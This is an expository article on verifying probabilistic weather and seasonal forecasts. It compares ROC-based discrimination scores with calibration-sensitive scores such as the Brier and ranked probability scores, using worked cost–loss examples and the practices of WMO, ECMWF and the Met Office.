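To compare two forecasts that each consist of three probabilities, imagine drawing a category at random from each and ignoring the draws that match. Let p(r) be the probability of category r in the forecast for the drier season and p′(r) the one for the wetter season, with the categories numbered from driest to wettest. The chance that the wetter season has the higher draw is

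F = Σ p(r) p′(s) / (1 − Σ p(r) p′(r))

where the sum on top runs over all pairs with s above r. The pair scores 1 if F is more than ½, 0 if it is less and ½ if it is equal, and D is the average score. With two categories D is the ordinary ROC area. If every season has its own rank and the forecasts are single values, 2D − 1 is Kendall's τ, a correlation that depends only on ranks.

Mason illustrates the score with ten invented forecasts:

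| Year | Below | Normal | Above | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 20% | 50% | 30% | above |
| 2002 | 20% | 55% | 25% | above |
| 2003 | 25% | 35% | 40% | above |
| 2004 | 15% | 30% | 55% | below |
| 2005 | 45% | 35% | 20% | normal |
| 2006 | 20% | 50% | 30% | above |
| 2007 | 35% | 40% | 25% | normal |
| 2008 | 20% | 50% | 30% | above |
| 2009 | 25% | 35% | 40% | above |
| 2010 | 40% | 35% | 25% | below |

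The year 2010 was dry and 2001 was wet. The draw for 2001 is higher with probability 0.425, and the two draws differ with probability 0.67, so F is 0.425/0.67, or 0.63, and the forecasts rank this pair correctly. For 2004 and 2005, F is 0.20, so they rank that pair incorrectly. The forecasts rank 19 of the 28 pairs correctly, so D is 0.68.

Yet the ranked probability skill score is about −0.005, so by this measure the forecasts are slightly worse than always giving each category a probability of a third. The ranked probability score adds the Brier scores for two events, an outcome below the lower cut-off and an outcome below the upper one. Mason blames what looks like hedging towards the middle category, which had the highest probability in five of the years but occurred in only one of them.

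A single year has a large effect on both results. The forecast for 2004 favoured above-normal rain but the season was dry, and that year accounts for eight of the nine wrong pairs. Without it, D would be 0.95 and the skill score about 0.10. If the forecasts carried no information, D would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 in a record like this, so 0.68 is only about one standard deviation above 0.5. The example shows that the two scores can disagree, but ten years are too few to show which forecasts are worth having.

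Mason's table also follows an investment of $100. The figures match those of an investor who each year divides all the money among the three categories in proportion to their forecast probabilities, and gets back three times the stake on the category that occurs. After ten years, $53.57 is left. The forecasts may well contain useful information, but an investor who believed the probabilities would have lost nearly half the money, which is the kind of harm Glahn had in mind.

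### What a calibration error costs

Meteorologists usually study the value of forecasts with the cost–loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. A user can either pay C for protection against bad weather or go unprotected and lose L if the bad weather comes. If the probability of bad weather is q, going unprotected costs qL on average, so the user should pay for protection when q exceeds C/L, the cost–loss ratio.

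Suppose that rain does £100 of damage to unprotected goods. The table gives the average daily expense over Ruth's and Karl's 200 days for users with different costs of protection. Users who take forecasts at face value protect their goods whenever the stated probability of rain exceeds the cost of protection divided by £100.

| Cost of protection | Best policy without forecasts | Ruth, face value | Karl, face value | Karl, adjusted threshold |
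|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £20 | £20 | £25 | £20 |
| £50 | £50 | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| £80 | £50 | £50 | £55 | £50 |

The user with a cost of £20 should protect the goods whenever the probability of rain is above 20 per cent. Ruth's forecasts are never lower than 30, so a user who follows her always protects them. A user who follows Karl does nothing on the 100 days when he says 5 per cent, and it rains on 30 of them. The losses come to £3,000, whereas protection would have cost £2,000. A user who knew Karl's record would have protected the goods on those days too. In the middle row Karl's overconfidence does no harm, because 95 and 70 are both above the user's threshold of 50 per cent, and 5 and 30 are both below it.

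Jolliffe and Stephenson's answer leaves out the fact that calibration determines which point on the ROC curve users reach when they take the forecast probabilities at face value. At a threshold of 20 per cent, Ruth's user has a hit rate and false alarm rate of 1, while Karl's user has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.3. Both points are on the same ROC curve.

The same thing happens with the overconfident seasonal model from earlier, which has half the proper noise and takes its cut-off from its own runs. In this example, the correlation is 0.5, an unprotected warm season causes a £1,000 loss, and protection costs £100 per season. Using calibrated forecasts reduces the average expense from £100, the cost of protecting every season, to £97. Taking the overconfident forecasts at face value raises it to £109, because the real chance of a warm season is 21 per cent when the model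 gives a probability of 10 per cent.

The user can get back to £97 by acting whenever the stated probability is above 1.3 per cent. But producing probabilities that low requires a large ensemble or a fitted distribution. If the probability is the share of nine runs that predict the event, the lowest value above zero is 11 per cent.

### Can users correct the forecasts themselves?

Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018) explain in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* that a user should adjust the threshold for acting to the forecast value at which the event actually occurs with a frequency of C/L. That value is C/L itself if the forecasts are calibrated, but otherwise it has to be estimated from past cases.

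The model that is half a standard deviation too warm provides a numerical example of Glahn's "dangerous game". The loss is again £1,000, but protection now costs £200, so the user should act when the real chance of a warm season exceeds 20 per cent. When the real chance is 20 per cent, the biased model forecasts 39.6 per cent. Suppose the user has worked this out, and the provider later removes the bias without the user's knowledge.

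| Forecasts | User acts above | Average expense |
|---|---|---|
| None (always protect) | – | £200 |
| Biased | 20% | £192 |
| Biased | 39.6% | £179 |
| Bias removed | 39.6% | £215 |
| Bias removed | 20% | £179 |

The adjustment saves £13 a season while the bias lasts. Once the provider removes the bias, the adjustment costs £36 a season, and the user would be better off ignoring the forecasts. With only one forecast a year, the user could take a long time to notice. Hindcasts from the corrected model would let the user work out a new threshold, but only if the provider publishes them and announces the change.

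Glahn is right about ordinary users, and Jolliffe and Stephenson said much the same. Glahn's argument is weaker for specialists who have the hindcasts and routinely recalibrate every new model version. They can reasonably choose the model that discriminates best.

### Potential and actual value

Wilks concluded that the ROC curve reflects potential rather than actual skill, because it doesn't respond to biases. Potential and actual skill can differ greatly. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives an example from ECMWF ensemble forecasts of unusually high pressure surfaces in the upper air in spring 2002. The ROC skill score stayed above 0.4 for all ten days of the forecast, but the Brier skill score fell to zero after day 8.

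Richardson explains the gap by asking which users each score represents. Define the value of a forecast as the share of the possible saving that it delivers:

V = (E_clim − E_forecast) / (E_clim − E_perfect)

E_clim is the average expense of the best fixed policy, either always or never protecting. The other two terms are the average expenses with the forecasts in question and with perfect forecasts. If users' cost–loss ratios are spread evenly from zero to one, the share of the possible saving they obtain together equals the Brier skill score. Ruth's users together obtain 16 per cent of the possible saving and Karl's obtain −9 per cent, matching the two forecasters' Brier skill scores.

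For a yes-or-no forecast, the ROC skill score equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is also the forecast's value to the users who benefit most, those whose ratio equals the base rate. This also holds for Ruth's and Karl's forecasts, because each has only two values, and a user with a ratio of 50 per cent gets a value of 0.4 from either. With more probability thresholds, the ROC skill score is higher than the value any user can get.

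The Brier and ROC skill scores differ most for rare events. For forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, made five days ahead, with a base rate of 2 per cent, the Brier skill score was 0.06 and the ROC skill score was 0.65. Users with low cost–loss ratios could get a value of about 0.6, but most others got no value. Low ratios may be common in practice. Richardson cites estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. He therefore treats the Brier and ROC skill scores as lower and upper bounds on the value of forecasts, and recommends using both.

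However, the lower bound doesn't always hold for individual users. Karl's user with a ratio of 20 per cent has a value of −0.5, far below Karl's Brier skill score of −0.09. Richardson also assumes, in his figures for the rain forecasts, that each user picks the best threshold, so those figures too describe potential value. He recommends giving users calibrated forecasts, whose probabilities they can use without adjustment. Wilks found that any single summary of value can depend very strongly on the assumed mix of users.

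A simulation by Loveday and colleagues shows how far potential and actual performance can differ. The true probabilities lay between zero and 50 per cent, and the event happened an eighth of the time. One forecaster stated the true probabilities, a second halved them, a third doubled them, and a fourth added random errors.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.100 |
| Halved | 0.106 |
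| True probabilities plus random errors | 0.108 |
| Doubled | 0.125 |

The original, halved and doubled forecasts discriminate equally well, because halving and doubling keep the forecasts in the same order. The forecasts with random errors discriminate less well but still have a better Brier score than the doubled ones. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.109, which is better than the doubled forecasts score. The doubled forecasts are therefore worse than none for users who trust them, if the probabilities at which those users would act are evenly spread.

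Real forecasters may also contribute mainly through calibration. Loveday and colleagues found that when meteorologists edited automated thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia, the Brier score improved primarily because calibration improved. Judging these meteorologists by discrimination alone would have missed most of what they added.

### Different users for different forecasts

The statistician David Hand raised another objection in 2009, which applies even to calibrated forecasts. He showed that one can read the ROC area as an average over users, but the mix of users then depends on which forecasts are being tested.

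Set L to 1 and let c be a user's cost–loss ratio. Compared with perfect forecasts, a false alarm costs this user c and a missed event 1 − c. With F₁ and F₀ again standing for random forecasts from before events and non-events, the average excess expense is

c(1 − π) P(F₀ > c) + (1 − c)π P(F₁ < c)

Now average this over users whose ratios have the same distribution as the forecasts, p(c). Because the forecasts are calibrated, c × p(c) equals π × p(c | x = 1), and (1 − c) × p(c) equals (1 − π) × p(c | x = 0). Each term then becomes π(1 − π) times the share of event and non-event pairs in the wrong order, so the total is

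2π(1 − π)(1 − A)

A larger area therefore means a smaller average expense, but the forecasts determine which users the average covers. Anna says 40 or 60 per cent equally often, so her area of 0.60 represents users with ratios of 40 and 60 per cent. Ben says 50 per cent on 92 days out of 100, and zero or 100 per cent on the rest. His area of 0.58 gives a weight of 92 per cent to users with a ratio of 50 per cent, and the other 8 per cent to users with ratios of zero and 100 per cent, who can't lose whatever the forecast. Hand thought it made no sense to compare two systems by different standards. He proposed using the same mix of ratios for every system, and called the result the H measure.

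Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that Hand's result depends on users choosing the best threshold for their costs. If the threshold is instead picked at random from the forecasts, whatever the user's ratio, and the ratios are spread evenly, the expected expense falls in a straight line as the ROC area rises, and the line is the same for every system with the same base rate. Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos answered in 2013 that assuming a random threshold is seldom if ever appropriate. They seem right about weather forecasts, since the assumption would mean that people with cheap precautions take them no more often than people with expensive ones.

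The area under the ROC curve is still the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, and this definition doesn't involve users. Hand's argument is a reason not to treat the area as a measure of average benefit.

### What forecasting centres do

Practice differs between weather and seasonal forecasts. Richardson (2024) reports in *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts* that WMO requires centres to exchange the continuous ranked probability score for ensemble weather forecasts. This score is the Brier score for falling below a cut-off, added up over every cut-off, so it responds to calibration as well as discrimination. The Brier score and ROC come from additional tables that WMO encourages centres to supply.

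Four of ECMWF's eight headline scores concern the ensemble, and three of those use the continuous ranked probability score. One of the three is the lead time at which the skill for rainfall drops to 10 per cent. The fourth ensemble score is the ROC area of the extreme forecast index for wind, and that index isn't a probability.

The ROC has a larger role in seasonal forecasting. WMO's long-range standard requires reliability diagrams only for very large regions. ECMWF publishes seasonal maps of the ROC skill score, with dots where the result is significant at the 95 per cent level. The Met Office maps the ROC area and colours places yellow, orange or red where it is 0.7 or higher. These maps show people whether past forecasts for their district discriminated, but not whether the probabilities are calibrated.

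The Met Office also publishes ROC curves for whole regions and suggests using them to choose a threshold for action. In its example, the event is a season in the warmest fifth over North America, and acting on forecasts above 40 per cent gives a hit rate of 44 per cent and a false alarm rate of 15 per cent. With a base rate of 20 per cent, the event then follows 0.088 / (0.088 + 0.12), or 42 per cent, of the warnings. That is low for forecasts that were all above 40 per cent, unless nearly all were only just above it, so the forecasts are probably overconfident. A user can find this out only because the Met Office states the threshold for that point on the curve.
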